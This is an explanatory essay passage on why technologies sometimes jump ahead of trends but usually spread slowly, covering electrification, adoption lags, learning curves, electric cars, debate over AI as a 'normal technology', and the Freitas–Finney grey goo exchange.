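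Bombs would have improved unusually fast even without the need for a critical mass, which could have prevented anyone from building small, weak nuclear bombs first. Physicists discovered fission less than seven years before the first nuclear explosion. Grace calculates that even if bombs had grown stronger gradually throughout those years, each year would have brought about a thousand years of progress at the earlier rate.

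Atomic bombs could not replicate themselves. Each one required material from enormous factories, and the United States had built only nine by the end of its 1946 tests.

A technology can also grow explosively without producing a discontinuity. Early in the Slammer outbreak, extrapolating the worm's exponential growth would have predicted each new count correctly, so the formula for exponential trends would give a jump of zero. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* explains that the investigation also excluded measures that start from zero, because going from none to some would count as infinitely many years of progress. A new self-replicating technology would start from zero and then grow smoothly. The shortage of self-replicators among the ten events is therefore only weak evidence that they are rare.

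A critic raised a related objection in the discussion of *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a follow-up study by Nuño Sempere. The critic said that the coronavirus pandemic might count as continuous by the investigation's standards, since case numbers followed a smooth curve, and proposed asking instead whether a change came too fast for the people affected to respond. That would be a better test of danger, though harder to apply to historical data.

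### Jumps and their effects on society

The *Great Eastern* and the Paris Gun changed little, despite their large jumps, while some famous inventions produced no clear jump. Penicillin is the most surprising of these. AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years in US deaths from syphilis between 1916 and 2015. Deaths became much rarer around the time penicillin arrived, but they fell fastest slightly before it could have been in wide use. An earlier drug, nicknamed the "magic bullet", already worked, and Grace found little sign that penicillin cured a larger share of the patients who took it. Penicillin's main advantage seems to have been that it was much less unpleasant, so more people were willing to be treated.

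Jumps were most common in features that were not the main purpose of the technology. The researchers classed 16 of their 38 trends as "product features", such as the size of a ship, and these averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests this may be because people search hardest for improvements in what they care about most, and usually find many small ones.

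Nuclear weapons fit this explanation fairly well. In 2014 dollars, AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that an additional bomb in 1946 cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it could replace, compared with about $10,400 for a ton of TNT itself. The comparison is rough because the price of TNT excludes the rest of a conventional bomb, but it shows no jump in explosive power per dollar. The cost advantage came a little later. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, an online essay, estimates that by 1950 nuclear bombing was about ten times cheaper than firebombing for the same number of deaths.

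Military power may also have lagged. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years, and commenters on the same essay disagree about whether it could have used that time to dominate the Soviet Union. The sceptics point out that the United States had fewer than 100 bombs in 1948, and that jet fighters could shoot down its slow bombers. They think even a 7,000-year jump in explosive power did not give it immediate command over a large, well-defended country.

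### The ship that was 400 years early, or 11

The size of a jump also depends on the curve fitted to the earlier data. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) compares the *Great Eastern* with the Royal Navy's largest warships, because the researchers had no long series for all ships. The record capacity of the warships, by an old measure of cargo space, rose from 1,522 tons in 1637 to 3,853 in 1855, an average of about 0.43 percent a year. At that rate, reaching the *Great Eastern*'s 22,990 tons would have taken another 419 years. It took three, so the jump was 416 years.

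But the warships had not grown at a steady rate. Their growth sped up, and a hyperbolic curve fits it well:

tonnage = 1 / (c(D − t))^(1/3)

Here c is a constant, t is the year, and D is the date when ship size becomes infinite, about 1869. On this curve, a ship of any size should have appeared by then, so a ship launched in 1858 could be at most 11 years early. The *Great Eastern*, launched that year, was 11 years early. The contrast is similar for the ship's weight, which was 407 years ahead of an exponential trend and about 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one.

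Neither baseline is satisfactory, because the exponential one leaves out an acceleration that was already visible and the hyperbolic one was certain to fail within a few years. Later ships suggest a figure between the two baselines' estimates. No other ship exceeded the *Great Eastern*'s length until 1899, or its internal volume until 1901, so it was about forty years ahead of its time.

The same problem would arise with any technology that speeds up its own improvement. Someone who expected exponential growth would see repeated jumps, while someone who expected hyperbolic growth would see an unbroken trend. In the Royal Navy's tonnage record, the researchers counted eleven jumps of more than ten years' progress when they assumed exponential growth and none when they assumed hyperbolic growth.

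### How reliable is the count?

Measuring jumps in years makes them look larger in slow-moving fields. The Pyramid of Djoser added about 50 metres to the height record, which counts as more than a thousand years of progress because the record had barely moved for millennia. The Burj Khalifa in Dubai added 319 metres to the record for buildings, which counts as 90 years. In a very fast field, almost nothing would qualify as a large jump. One commenter on Sempere's study considered a secret AI project that cost 10,000 times as much as the projects then known. At the rate at which the computing power behind AI was growing, the project would have been slightly less than four years ahead of the trend.

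The list also rests on personal judgement and on data that Grace calls somewhat unreliable. Grace expected further checking to change many details, but would have been surprised if the list of ten gained or lost more than three events.

Sempere tried to avoid the bias towards sudden-looking cases by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology. Sempere judged that 19 had a sudden jump, 13 might have had one and 18 probably did not. Twelve of the possible jumps were big, or 24 percent of the sample. Sempere based these judgements mostly on each technology's Wikipedia entry, and some are doubtful. For example, Sempere lists the MOSFET, the type of transistor that made modern chips possible, as a probable big jump. Critics in the *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism* replied that the MOSFET was at first slower and less reliable than its rival, and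 that computing power per dollar kept improving at practically the same rate when it appeared.

A member of the original team noted that the team had already investigated eight of Sempere's technologies and found jumps in three, all large and robust. If the same share of the twelve big jumps held up, about one technology in ten would have had a large, robust jump at some point in its history, which is close to Sempere's own estimate. The chance for any particular invention is probably lower, because entries such as "aviation" cover many inventions. Sempere puts the chance in any particular year far lower, at about 0.1 percent. AI Impacts found the same average rate across its trends, but the agreement may be partly luck, because the two studies chose their cases so differently.

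In later work, Korzekwa looked at what happens before and after a breakthrough. First versions were nearly always poor. The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship, and Alcock and Brown crash-landed at the end of the first nonstop transatlantic flight. The atomic bomb was an exception, because its makers needed a usable weapon quickly. Rapid progress had often begun before the famous invention, which made the measured jump smaller, and progress tended to speed up afterward. Korzekwa had not tested these patterns rigorously, and gave about even odds that at least one was mostly wrong.

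The investigation's data give some support to the last pattern. Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump. Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking, but if it is right, a jump makes further fast progress more likely. Progress can also speed up without a jump. Optical fibre cut the doubling time of telecommunications performance from six years to two, but never put the record even ten years ahead of the trend.

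## Why do most transformative technologies spread slowly?

Thomas Edison's first central power stations date from 1881, but American factory productivity did not surge until the 1920s. Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford, made this delay famous in his 1990 article *The Dynamo and the Computer*. Computers were then spreading through offices with little visible effect on productivity, and David argued that the same had happened with electricity. *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023) quotes his central comparison: the first light bulbs and power stations were about as old in 1900 as the first microprocessor was in 1990.

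### Electric motors in American factories

Most of the figures below come from *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983). Some of the adoption figures come from *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000).

| Year | Electric motors' share of power driving factory machinery | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1889 | Under 0.5% | 127 |
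| 1899 | About 5% | 146 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 |
| 1919 | About half | 187 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 |

Output per hour rose by 12 percent in the ten years to 1919 and by 72 percent in the ten years after that.

Before electricity, one steam engine or water wheel usually drove a whole factory. It turned a metal shaft that ran below the ceiling along the length of each floor, and belts carried the motion down to the machines. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and turning them took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. A single breakdown could stop a whole room. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shaft, regardless of the order of the work.

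Factory owners at first used electricity to turn their existing shafts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms through the old arrangement of belts and pulleys. During the 1890s, engineers began to divide machines into groups and give each group a short shaft with its own motor. That typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent. But fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3 percent of production costs, so the saving was less than 1 percent of those costs.

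The large gains came from unit drive, in which every machine has its own motor. Owners could arrange machines in the order of the work, run cranes overhead where the shafts had been, and put up lighter buildings, since the roof no longer had to hold tonnes of shafting. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarized reports from manufacturers who had switched to electric drive. Their output had often risen by 20 or 30 percent with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works thought electric drive worth having even if it used several times as much power as shafts and belts.

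An owner needed a different factory to get all of this. David argues that owners delayed because their old factories still worked, so replacing them was not profitable. They also needed architects and electrical engineers who knew how to lay out such a plant, which those experts could learn only by building many of them in different industries and places. One shoe factory in Maine was still turning its line shafts with an electric motor in 1962.

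Damron's *Gains from factory electrification*, a study of North Carolina between 1905 and 1926, found that established manufacturers could not take full advantage of electricity because they had already invested in older equipment. They also depended on long-distance transmission lines and on lenders willing to finance the change. The BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* adds that new limits on immigration made American workers more expensive, which gave owners a reason to get more out of each one.

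Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020), in *Powering Up Productivity*, offer a simpler explanation, that electricity was not yet worth buying for most factories. They followed manufacturing industries in large urban counties from 1890 to 1940. Early power lines could not carry electricity far at a reasonable cost, so a factory near a hydroelectric plant had a large advantage, especially if its industry used a lot of energy. By 1920, energy-intensive industries had gained about 10 percent more in productivity, relative to other industries, in counties within 70 kilometres of hydropower than in counties farther away. The gains began around 1900, and within about ten years of electricity's arrival these industries had also changed their equipment and mix of workers.

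David's own price figures fit this explanation. The real price of electric power fell by only 1.3 percent a year between 1892 and 1902, but by 6.8 percent a year over the next decade and 10 percent a year from 1912 to 1920. The results from Fiszbein and colleagues suggest that factories could reorganize fairly quickly once power was cheap, and that David's account puts too much weight on how hard this was. Because they compare places and industries with one another, their results don't show how much of the national surge in the 1920s was due to electricity.

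Some delay would have occurred anyway. When a technology spreads along an S-curve, the most users switch per year near the midpoint, so a cost-saving technology adds most to productivity growth around then. Its use grows fastest in percentage terms at the very beginning, when it is still too rare to affect overall productivity. American factories passed the midpoint of their switch to electric power around 1920.

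The ratio of small electric motors to all factory power grew by 26.2 percent a year from 1899 to 1914, and computers' share of the services provided by business equipment grew by 26.4 percent a year from 1979 to 1997. David thought the match was probably a coincidence, and warned that the history of electrification did not guarantee a productivity surge from computers.

### How long countries wait

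By the best-known estimate, technologies reach a country an average of 45 years after their invention. The estimate comes from *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010), which uses two centuries of data on 15 technologies in 166 countries, covering transport, telecommunications, computing, health care, steel and electricity.

Records rarely show when a country first adopted something, so Comin and Hobijn worked it out from the shape of the later growth. In their model, a technology consists of many versions, such as successive models of tractor. The first few versions a country adopts add a lot to what the technology can do there, and later ones add less, so growth is steep at first and then flattens. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, write the curve as

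y = β₁ + β₂t + β₃ ln(t − τ − D)

where y is the logarithm of the amount of the technology in use, t is the year, τ is the year of invention and D is the adoption lag. The logarithm on the right is what reveals the lag. Between the fifth and tenth years after adoption it rises by 0.69, but between the fiftieth and fifty-fifth it rises by only 0.10. A country whose curve is still bending sharply must have started recently, even if it already uses a great deal of the technology.

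The data allowed precise and plausible estimates for about two-thirds of the 1,278 technology-country pairs. Comin and Hobijn's 2008 draft put the average lag at 47 years with a standard deviation of 39 years, so few cases are close to the average. Differences between technologies accounted for 54 percent of the variation, and differences between countries for only 18 percent. The average also includes many countries far from where a technology began, so it is a poor guide to how quickly an invention changes the country that produced it.

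Newer technologies have reached countries sooner after their invention, and Comin and Hobijn found this trend throughout the two centuries they studied, long before digital technology. Fink and colleagues, at the World Intellectual Property Organization, extended the data to 31 technologies, including recent digital ones and renewable energy. The average lag is 41 years, but it falls from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000. The real fall may be smaller, because a technology invented in 2005 can't yet have a lag of 50 years, and the countries that will adopt it last are not in the data yet.

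After a technology reaches a country, it still has to spread within it. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022), by Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri, therefore estimates both how late technologies came to each country and how heavily people use them. An earlier paper by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that countries' use of a typical technology converged at about 4 percent a year. At that rate, half of the gap between two countries closes in about 17 years. Convergence was three times faster for technologies developed since 1925 than for older ones. By Fink and colleagues' figures, developing economies use technologies about half as intensively as advanced economies do, even after adopting them.

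### Old equipment, missing skills and rules

Electrification shows why durable equipment slows adoption even when everyone agrees that the new technology is better. Suppose an old factory makes a chair for $8 in wages, power and materials. A new factory could make it for $6, plus $3 a chair for the building and machines. The owner of the old factory has already paid for it and would lose a dollar a chair by switching. Someone starting from nothing would choose the new design, because an old-style factory would also cost $3 a chair to build. The new technology therefore spreads mainly as old factories wear out or the industry grows. If factories last forty years and the industry isn't growing, replacing half of them takes twenty years.

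New technologies also depend on other new things. Fink and colleagues give the example of the car, which was of limited use without roads, petrol stations and repair shops. David's list for a general-purpose technology, one with uses across the whole economy, includes new equipment, skills, forms of organization, property law, regulation and tastes. Putting all of these in place typically takes decades. Productivity can fall in the meantime, because firms spend money on experiments that fail and their old equipment loses value.

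Computers show how long the learning can take. By the 1990s, personal computers matched the mainframes of earlier decades, yet many companies used them mainly as screens for their existing mainframes. Software makers kept adding features that few people used, and less skilled users spent much of their time adjusting to new systems. David noted that companies tended to start with whatever required the least reorganization. Factory owners had done the same when they attached electric motors to the old shafts.

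Regulation can slow a technology directly. A new medicine has to be tested in people before doctors can prescribe it, and these trials usually last years because researchers have to wait to see what happens to patients. But rules and standards can also speed up adoption. The internet's common standards made it possible to set up nearly all personal computers the same way, so companies could connect to each other's computers as well as their own.

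### Why one slow step matters so much

Even a technology that everyone adopts may speed up only part of a job. If a share s of the work becomes k times faster and the rest stays as it was, a job that used to take one hour takes (1 − s) + s/k hours. The whole job therefore speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − s + s/k)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that adding processors to a computer would do little to speed up the parts of a program that have to run in sequence.

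| Share of the work sped up | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

If 95 percent of a job becomes instant, the whole job is 20 times faster and cannot get faster until somebody speeds up the remaining 5 percent. Making half the job instant only doubles the speed.

The same formula applies to costs. Devine estimates that driving the machinery was about a twentieth of a factory's costs, so even free power would have let owners produce only about 5 percent more for the same money. The gains of 20 or 30 percent were possible because electric motors let owners change the rest of the factory. The formula assumes that the rest of the work stays the same, but technologies with large effects often make people reorganize it.

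Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organization Coefficient Giving, argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that a few tasks left to people would not hold back an automated economy for long. According to Binder, if people still had to do one task in 20, everyone who used to do the other 19 could move to that one. Production could then grow 20-fold, the same factor as in the table, before it ran short of workers, and by then engineers would probably have automated the last task too. The argument works for tasks where adding workers raises output, provided that the displaced workers can learn them, but it works less well for tasks that simply take time. Twenty times as many doctors could run twenty times as many trials, but each trial would last as long as before.

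### Learning curves

Some feedbacks do speed adoption up, but each turn of the loop takes time because somebody has to build the product and somebody else has to buy it. The best-documented is the learning curve. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about 20 percent each time the total number built doubled. The general form, now known as Wright's law, is

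c = c₁X^(−b)

where c is the cost of a unit, X is the total number produced so far, c₁ is the cost of the first unit, and b measures how fast producers learn. A fall of 20 percent per doubling corresponds to a b of 0.32. Ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold increase in total production, then cut the cost by almost 90 percent.

Solar panels have followed such a curve for half a century. According to Our World in Data, each doubling of global installed solar capacity has lowered the price of panels by about 20 percent. Panels cost about $106 per watt in 1976 and $0.38 in 2019, adjusted for inflation.

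Whether this loop can run by itself depends on the buyers. Suppose that a 1 percent fall in price raises yearly sales by e percent. Yearly sales are also the rate at which total production grows, so

dX/dt = a·X^(be)

with a constant a. This is the growth law that Freitas and Merkle used for replicators, and the threshold is again a power of one. With b at 0.32, e has to be above 3.1 for falling prices alone to produce growth that is faster than exponential. If e is 2, the power is 0.64, and total production grows more and more slowly in percentage terms. Solar power had help from outside the loop. Japan, Germany and later China subsidized panels for years while they were still too expensive to compete, and so paid for many of the early doublings.

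Buyers may also respond unevenly to falling prices. Once solar power becomes cheaper than coal in a region, a further small drop in price can open most of the market there. Most claims of a solar tipping point depend on such a jump in demand.

Wright's law may also overstate how much production lowers costs. If production grows exponentially, a cost that falls by a fixed percentage every year for any reason will follow exactly the same curve. Solar costs fell partly because of research, cheaper silicon and larger factories, and the data cannot fully separate these effects from the experience gained through production. If research would have lowered the price anyway, subsidies for buyers sped up the decline by less than the curve suggests.

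### Network effects and lock-in

Some products become more useful as more people own them. A telephone is of little use if nobody else has one, and a computer that many people own attracts more software. The economist Brian Arthur showed in 1989 how these network effects can tip an entire market towards one product. In his model, two kinds of customer arrive in random order. One kind prefers technology A and the other prefers B, but both benefit more from a technology that many others have already bought.

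Suppose each customer would pay $10 extra for the one they prefer, and each earlier sale makes a technology worth $1 more. Someone who prefers B will still buy A if

n_A − n_B > 10

where n_A and n_B are the numbers sold so far. Until then, each customer buys their own favourite, so the lead moves up and down like a running count of coin tosses. Once A is 11 sales ahead, both kinds of customer choose A and its lead can only grow. If the two kinds are equally common, this takes 121 sales on average (the square of 11), and which technology wins depends on who happened to arrive early. The winner need not be the better technology.

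By the mid-1980s, personal computers were rapidly displacing specialized word-processing machines. Dozens of firms wrote programs for the main types of personal computer, while each maker of word processors supplied its own software and fell behind. David thought the shift to personal computers had discouraged software designed for particular jobs, which might have raised productivity more, but he saw no way to measure whether the shift was a mistake.

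After a market has tipped, lock-in slows the adoption of whatever comes next, because a new product has to be enough better to make up for everything that already works with the old one. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, mention the QWERTY keyboard, which dates from a typewriter patent of 1878 and is still the standard. Economists dispute whether it is worse than its rivals, but Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use "lock-in" only to mean that changing course has become extremely difficult, whether or not the course was good.

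### Have solar power and electric cars tipped?

Femke Nijsse and colleagues argued in 2023 that solar power may already have passed its tipping point. In their model, solar comes to dominate global electricity by mid-century even without new climate policies. They also listed obstacles that could prevent this, including weak grids, material shortages, a lack of finance in poorer countries, and opposition from regions that depend on fossil fuels.

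The world took about seventy years to install its first terawatt of solar capacity, which it reached in 2022, and less than three years to install the second. Solar still supplied only about 7 percent of the world's electricity in 2024. The prediction fits the evidence so far, but it remains mostly untested, because adding the next 40 percent to grids will be harder than adding the first 7.

Predictions for electric cars are easier to check. In July 2022 Bloomberg reported that the United States had passed a tipping point, because fully electric cars had reached 5 percent of new sales. In 18 other countries, sales had accelerated after reaching that share. If the United States followed their path, a quarter of its new cars could be electric by the end of 2025.

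The US electric car market had not reached a tipping point by 2025. According to the research firm Cox Automotive, electric cars made up about 8 percent of US sales that year. Their share reached a record of about 10 percent in the third quarter, when buyers were hurrying to use a federal tax credit that expired on 30 September, and dropped to about 6 percent in the fourth. Some of the drop was temporary, since many people had bought early. But a market past its tipping point would have kept growing without the credit, and this one shrank slightly over the year as a whole.

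Elsewhere the switch has gone much further. In 2025 electric cars were about 96 percent of new sales in Norway and 23 percent in Britain. Electric cars and plug-in hybrids together were about half of new sales in China and a quarter worldwide. Norway is the strongest case for a tipping point, but its government taxes petrol cars heavily, and nobody knows how many Norwegians would go back to petrol if those taxes ended. Because people keep cars for many years, only about three in ten cars on Norway's roads were electric by the end of 2025.

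The failed American forecast suggests that a threshold seen in one country does not automatically apply to another. Five percent of sales marked the start of rapid growth in countries where policy, prices and access to charging stations were all becoming more favorable to electric cars. Reaching that share did not cause the growth in the way that adding one more layer of graphite and uranium made the chain reaction in Fermi's pile self-sustaining.

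### Is AI a normal technology?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly too. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI's effects will depend on people and institutions adapting, as electricity's did, and that this will probably take decades. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a technology can be normal in their sense and still have large effects.

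The argument depends on the stages between a new capability and its effects. In slides on the essay, Narayanan uses programming as an example. AI code editors are already on sale and some people make simple apps with AI, while the last stage might bring software tailored to each person. Narayanan also points out that tests of models do not show whether the products are useful.

The essay predicts even slower adoption where mistakes are dangerous. One of its examples is a program from the health-software company Epic that was meant to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had done well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and raised many false alarms. One problem was that it took into account whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of its "predictions" came after the doctor had noticed the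 infection.

The strongest evidence that such technologies can spread quickly is the adoption of generative AI. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming surveyed working-age American adults and found that about 55 percent used it in August 2025, less than three years after the release of ChatGPT. Three years after the first mass-market versions, the figures were about 20 percent for the personal computer and 30 percent for the internet. Binder also cites the faster adoption of generative AI, and sees it as part of a decades-long trend towards faster diffusion.

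The comparison somewhat favors AI. A personal computer in 1984 cost thousands of dollars, whereas most people could try a chatbot for free on a phone or computer they already had. Getting those devices to people was the slow part, and it had already happened. The number of users also doesn't show how much they use the technology, a distinction that Comin and Mestieri draw between countries. Narayanan and Kapoor note that in August 2024, when about 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, it was in use for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. A year later, Bick and colleagues put the figure at nearly 6 percent. The share has grown fast but is still low, roughly where factory electrification stood in 1899.

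Some critics accept that AI's effects may come slowly but still reject the label "normal". *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, argues that a gradual change can be different in kind from anything before it, so gradual effects would not show that AI is normal. This seems logically right, but it doesn't refute the forecast of slow diffusion.

Binder disputes the forecast, arguing that if AI systems become able to do any desk job, their spread will resemble the arrival of many skilled workers more than the spread of cars. A company doesn't have to redesign its office before a new colleague can start. Slow adoption work held electricity back, but AI systems could do much of this kind of work themselves, such as redesigning processes, writing missing software and training staff. Binder therefore expects diffusion to delay an automated economy by only a few years.

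Software development is the best place to look for early signs of this, and adoption there has been very fast. Binder reports that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. But those companies face few of the usual obstacles. Their staff know the technology better than anyone, the work is already digital, and a programmer can often test code within minutes and throw it away if it fails. A hospital that wants to use AI for diagnosis has to connect it to old record systems, and an AI system could write the software for that quickly. But the hospital also has to establish who is liable for the AI's mistakes, which needs agreement among lawyers, insurers and regulators, and find out whether its patients do better, which takes as long as the patients take to recover.

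## Could self-replicating nanomachines consume the living world?

"Grey goo" is the fear that microscopic machines could feed on living things in the open environment and turn all life into copies of themselves. Unlike electric motors or solar panels, such machines would not need customers to spread.

Eric Drexler raised the danger in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He proposed "assemblers", devices far too small to see that would build things by putting molecules in place one at a time. He later called this molecular manufacturing, which means using machines to guide chemical reactions by holding reactive molecules in exact positions. Assemblers could build almost anything, including more assemblers. Drexler hoped they would cure diseases and make most goods very cheap, but he also warned that tough artificial "bacteria" could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days".

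The fear reached a much larger audience in April 2000, when Wired magazine published *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay by Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems. Joy (2000) argued that robots, engineered organisms and nanomachines share "a dangerous amplifying factor", the ability to copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes only once, one of these can become many. He also thought small groups could build them without rare materials or large factories. Physicists had persuaded Joy that nanotechnology might never work, but in 1999 another physicist reported that circuits made of single molecules had become practical. Joy then came to expect the breakthrough to assemblers within 20 years, but that time has passed and nobody has built one.

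### Two hours to convert the biosphere

In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas (2000) estimated how fast self-replicating nanomachines could spread. He started with the smallest machine that seemed plausible, which had about 70 million atoms and weighed about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg. In one of Drexler's designs, a molecular arm places a million pieces per second, so two arms would need 35 seconds to place 70 million atoms one at a time. Freitas assumed a replication time of about 100 seconds, compared with 15 to 20 minutes for the fastest bacteria.

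If new parts start work as soon as they are ready, as in the pooled lunar factories, the total mass of machines grows as

M = M₀e^(t/τ)

where M₀ is the starting mass, t is the time elapsed and τ is the replication time. The limit on M comes from carbon, because the machines would consist largely of diamond-like material. All living things together weigh about 5 × 10¹⁵ kg and are about 23 percent carbon, enough for roughly 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg of machines. Solving for the time gives

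t = τ ln(M / M₀) = 100 × ln(1.2 × 10¹⁵ / 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸) ≈ 7,600 seconds

or a little over two hours. If each machine has to be complete before it starts copying, the population needs 109 doublings of 100 seconds each, which takes about three hours. The starting mass matters surprisingly little. Releasing a kilogram of machines instead of a single one would cut the time by only about half, whereas a replication time of one day would stretch the three hours to more than three months.

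### Distance, sulphur and heat

The two-hour figure applies if the machines are already everywhere. Machines released at a single site would have to travel halfway round the planet, about 20,000 km. Machines this small could move no faster than the wind, roughly 10 metres a second, so the trip would take at least 23 days, which Freitas rounds up to 30. The time falls with the square root of the number of release sites, to about six hours with 10,000 sites and 40 minutes with a million. Distance would therefore slow an accident much more than an attack, since an attacker could scatter the machines from aircraft.

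Scarce elements are a second limit. The diamond-like designs that Freitas examined were 4 to 8 percent sulphur by weight, but the human body, his stand-in for living matter, is only 0.2 percent sulphur. A machine would have to process 19 to 41 times its own weight to collect enough. If replication time rose in proportion, each replication would take two to four days instead of two hours. Designers could probably reduce the need for some scarce elements, so this limit applies more to particular designs than to goo in general.

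Waste heat is harder to avoid. Freitas assumed, following Drexler, that the machines would give off about 100 megajoules for each kilogram they built. The Earth settles at the temperature at which it radiates as much energy as it receives:

sunlight + heat from machines = AεσT⁴

A is the Earth's surface area, ε measures how well the surface radiates, σ is a physical constant and T is the temperature in kelvin. Warming the planet by 4°C takes about 10¹⁶ watts, roughly a thousand times humanity's power use in 2000. Machines that had to stay below this power could add only a fixed mass each second, so their growth would slow from exponential to linear. The table gives Freitas's results for the last doubling, when the machines consume whatever is left.

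| Warming | Last doubling at 100 MJ per kg | Last doubling at 10 MJ per kg |
|---|---|---|
| 4°C | About 20 months | 2 months |
| 19°C | 4 months | 12 days |
| 92°C (water boils) | 12 days | About a day |

Freitas concluded that self-replicating nanomachines that raised global temperatures by 4°C would need about 20 months to consume the living world, which would leave plenty of time for a defence. Faster nanomachines would run hotter and be easier to detect.

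The 20-month estimate needs two corrections. First, it covers only the last doubling. Under a fixed heat limit, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, so the earlier ones together add about another 20 months. Second, it is based on the last doubling giving off about 5 × 10²³ joules, but Freitas estimates elsewhere in the paper that burning the entire biosphere would release about 10²³. With both corrections, the process would take closer to eight months.

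### Would anyone notice in time?

The programmer Hal Finney replied on an internet mailing list within weeks. In *Freitas on Gray Goo* (2000), he pointed out that the 20-month figure describes goo that slows itself down to avoid detection, which would be pointless once it was consuming cities. Freitas also gave a faster case, in which the machines warm the planet to 27°C and finish in about seven months. If they used 10 megajoules per kilogram instead of the 100 Freitas assumed, they would finish in three weeks. Freitas had defended the higher figure on the grounds that early machines would be wasteful, but plants already use only about 38 megajoules for each kilogram of carbon they fix.

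A day later, in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, Finney (2000) described a worse case. Suppose someone spreads the machines as dust for months before they start to grow, so that there are billions of starting points. They then copy themselves every 100 seconds and make no attempt to hide. Their heat reaches the 4°C level only when they have converted about 0.0001 percent of living matter. After six or seven more doublings, or about 11 minutes, they give off enough heat to boil water all over the world. Converting the rest would take another three weeks, but everything would already be dead. (Finney rounded heavily, and Freitas's formula gives a little over five doublings.)

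The 11 minutes refer to the machines' heat output, because the equation gives only the temperature at which the Earth would eventually settle. Freitas's figure for the heat capacity of the atmosphere implies that even the final output would warm the air by only about 6°C a day, although the plants underneath the machines could reach boiling point in about an hour. This delay strengthens Finney's objection, because the air would warm by less than 0.2°C a day at the output Freitas treats as the threshold for detection, and thermometers would show almost nothing before it was too late. Satellites that measured infrared radiation directly would detect the heat sooner. Robert Bradbury, who had helped Freitas with the paper, thought that infrared telescopes pointed at the Earth could reveal a release on the day it happened. Finney answered that widely scattered machines might not produce detectable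 hot spots, and that there would be too many sites to attack.

Grey goo might also destroy living things while producing less heat. *Re: poly: New paper on Grey Goo problem* (McCluskey, 2000) notes that the machines need not convert everything they destroy. If they turned a tenth of the local plants and animals into copies and only cut up the rest, destruction could spread about ten times faster for the same heat. The relevant limit is the minimum energy needed to kill living things, which Freitas did not calculate.

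Freitas's "grey dust" would give the least warning. These solar-powered machines would float in the air and build copies of themselves from its carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen. Starting from one machine, and ignoring the time needed to spread, they would block 1 percent of sunlight after 1.85 days, the first measurable dimming, and practically all of it about three and a half hours later, at two days. Freitas thought that dust monitors could detect the machines earlier, and proposed a fleet of defensive robots that would sweep the atmosphere with microscopic nets in about 24 hours.

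These defences would themselves need very advanced nanotechnology. In Freitas's most ambitious plan, 10²¹ robots enter and inspect every plant and animal cell on Earth about once a year. Finney objected that the plan pairs defenders this sophisticated with goo less efficient than a green plant, and he expected goo to be possible long before the shield. Joy called such a shield "outlandishly dangerous". Finney's argument about early warning is the stronger one. Freitas showed that waste heat limits how quickly machines could convert the biosphere, but not that anyone could save it. The exchange also depends on the assumption that a machine copies itself in 100 seconds. If copying took a day, Finney's 11 minutes would be about a week.

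### The blacksmith's tools

By 2004 Drexler no longer thought that molecular manufacturing needed anything like goo. *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, a paper he wrote with Chris Phoenix that year, explains why. A blacksmith can use a hammer, tongs and an anvil to make another hammer, tongs and anvil, but the tools can't multiply on their own because they need a smith, iron and fuel. Tools that can be used to make copies of themselves, but only with outside help, are autoproductive.

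A nanofactory, a desktop machine full of molecular tools, would also be autoproductive. It could make the parts for another nanofactory, but an efficient design would leave out three things that goo needs:

- **Mobility.** The tools would stay fixed in place, with conveyors to bring them materials.
- **A description of itself.** An outside computer would send the instructions, so the tools would not have to carry them.
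- **Digestion.** The factory would run on purified chemicals. Breaking down leaves or soil would take a great deal of extra machinery and would not improve the products.

Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, pictured a bulky box with a fan and small rubber feet, no more mobile than a desktop printer. He regretted not describing it that way from the start, and called grey goo "an obsolete distraction".

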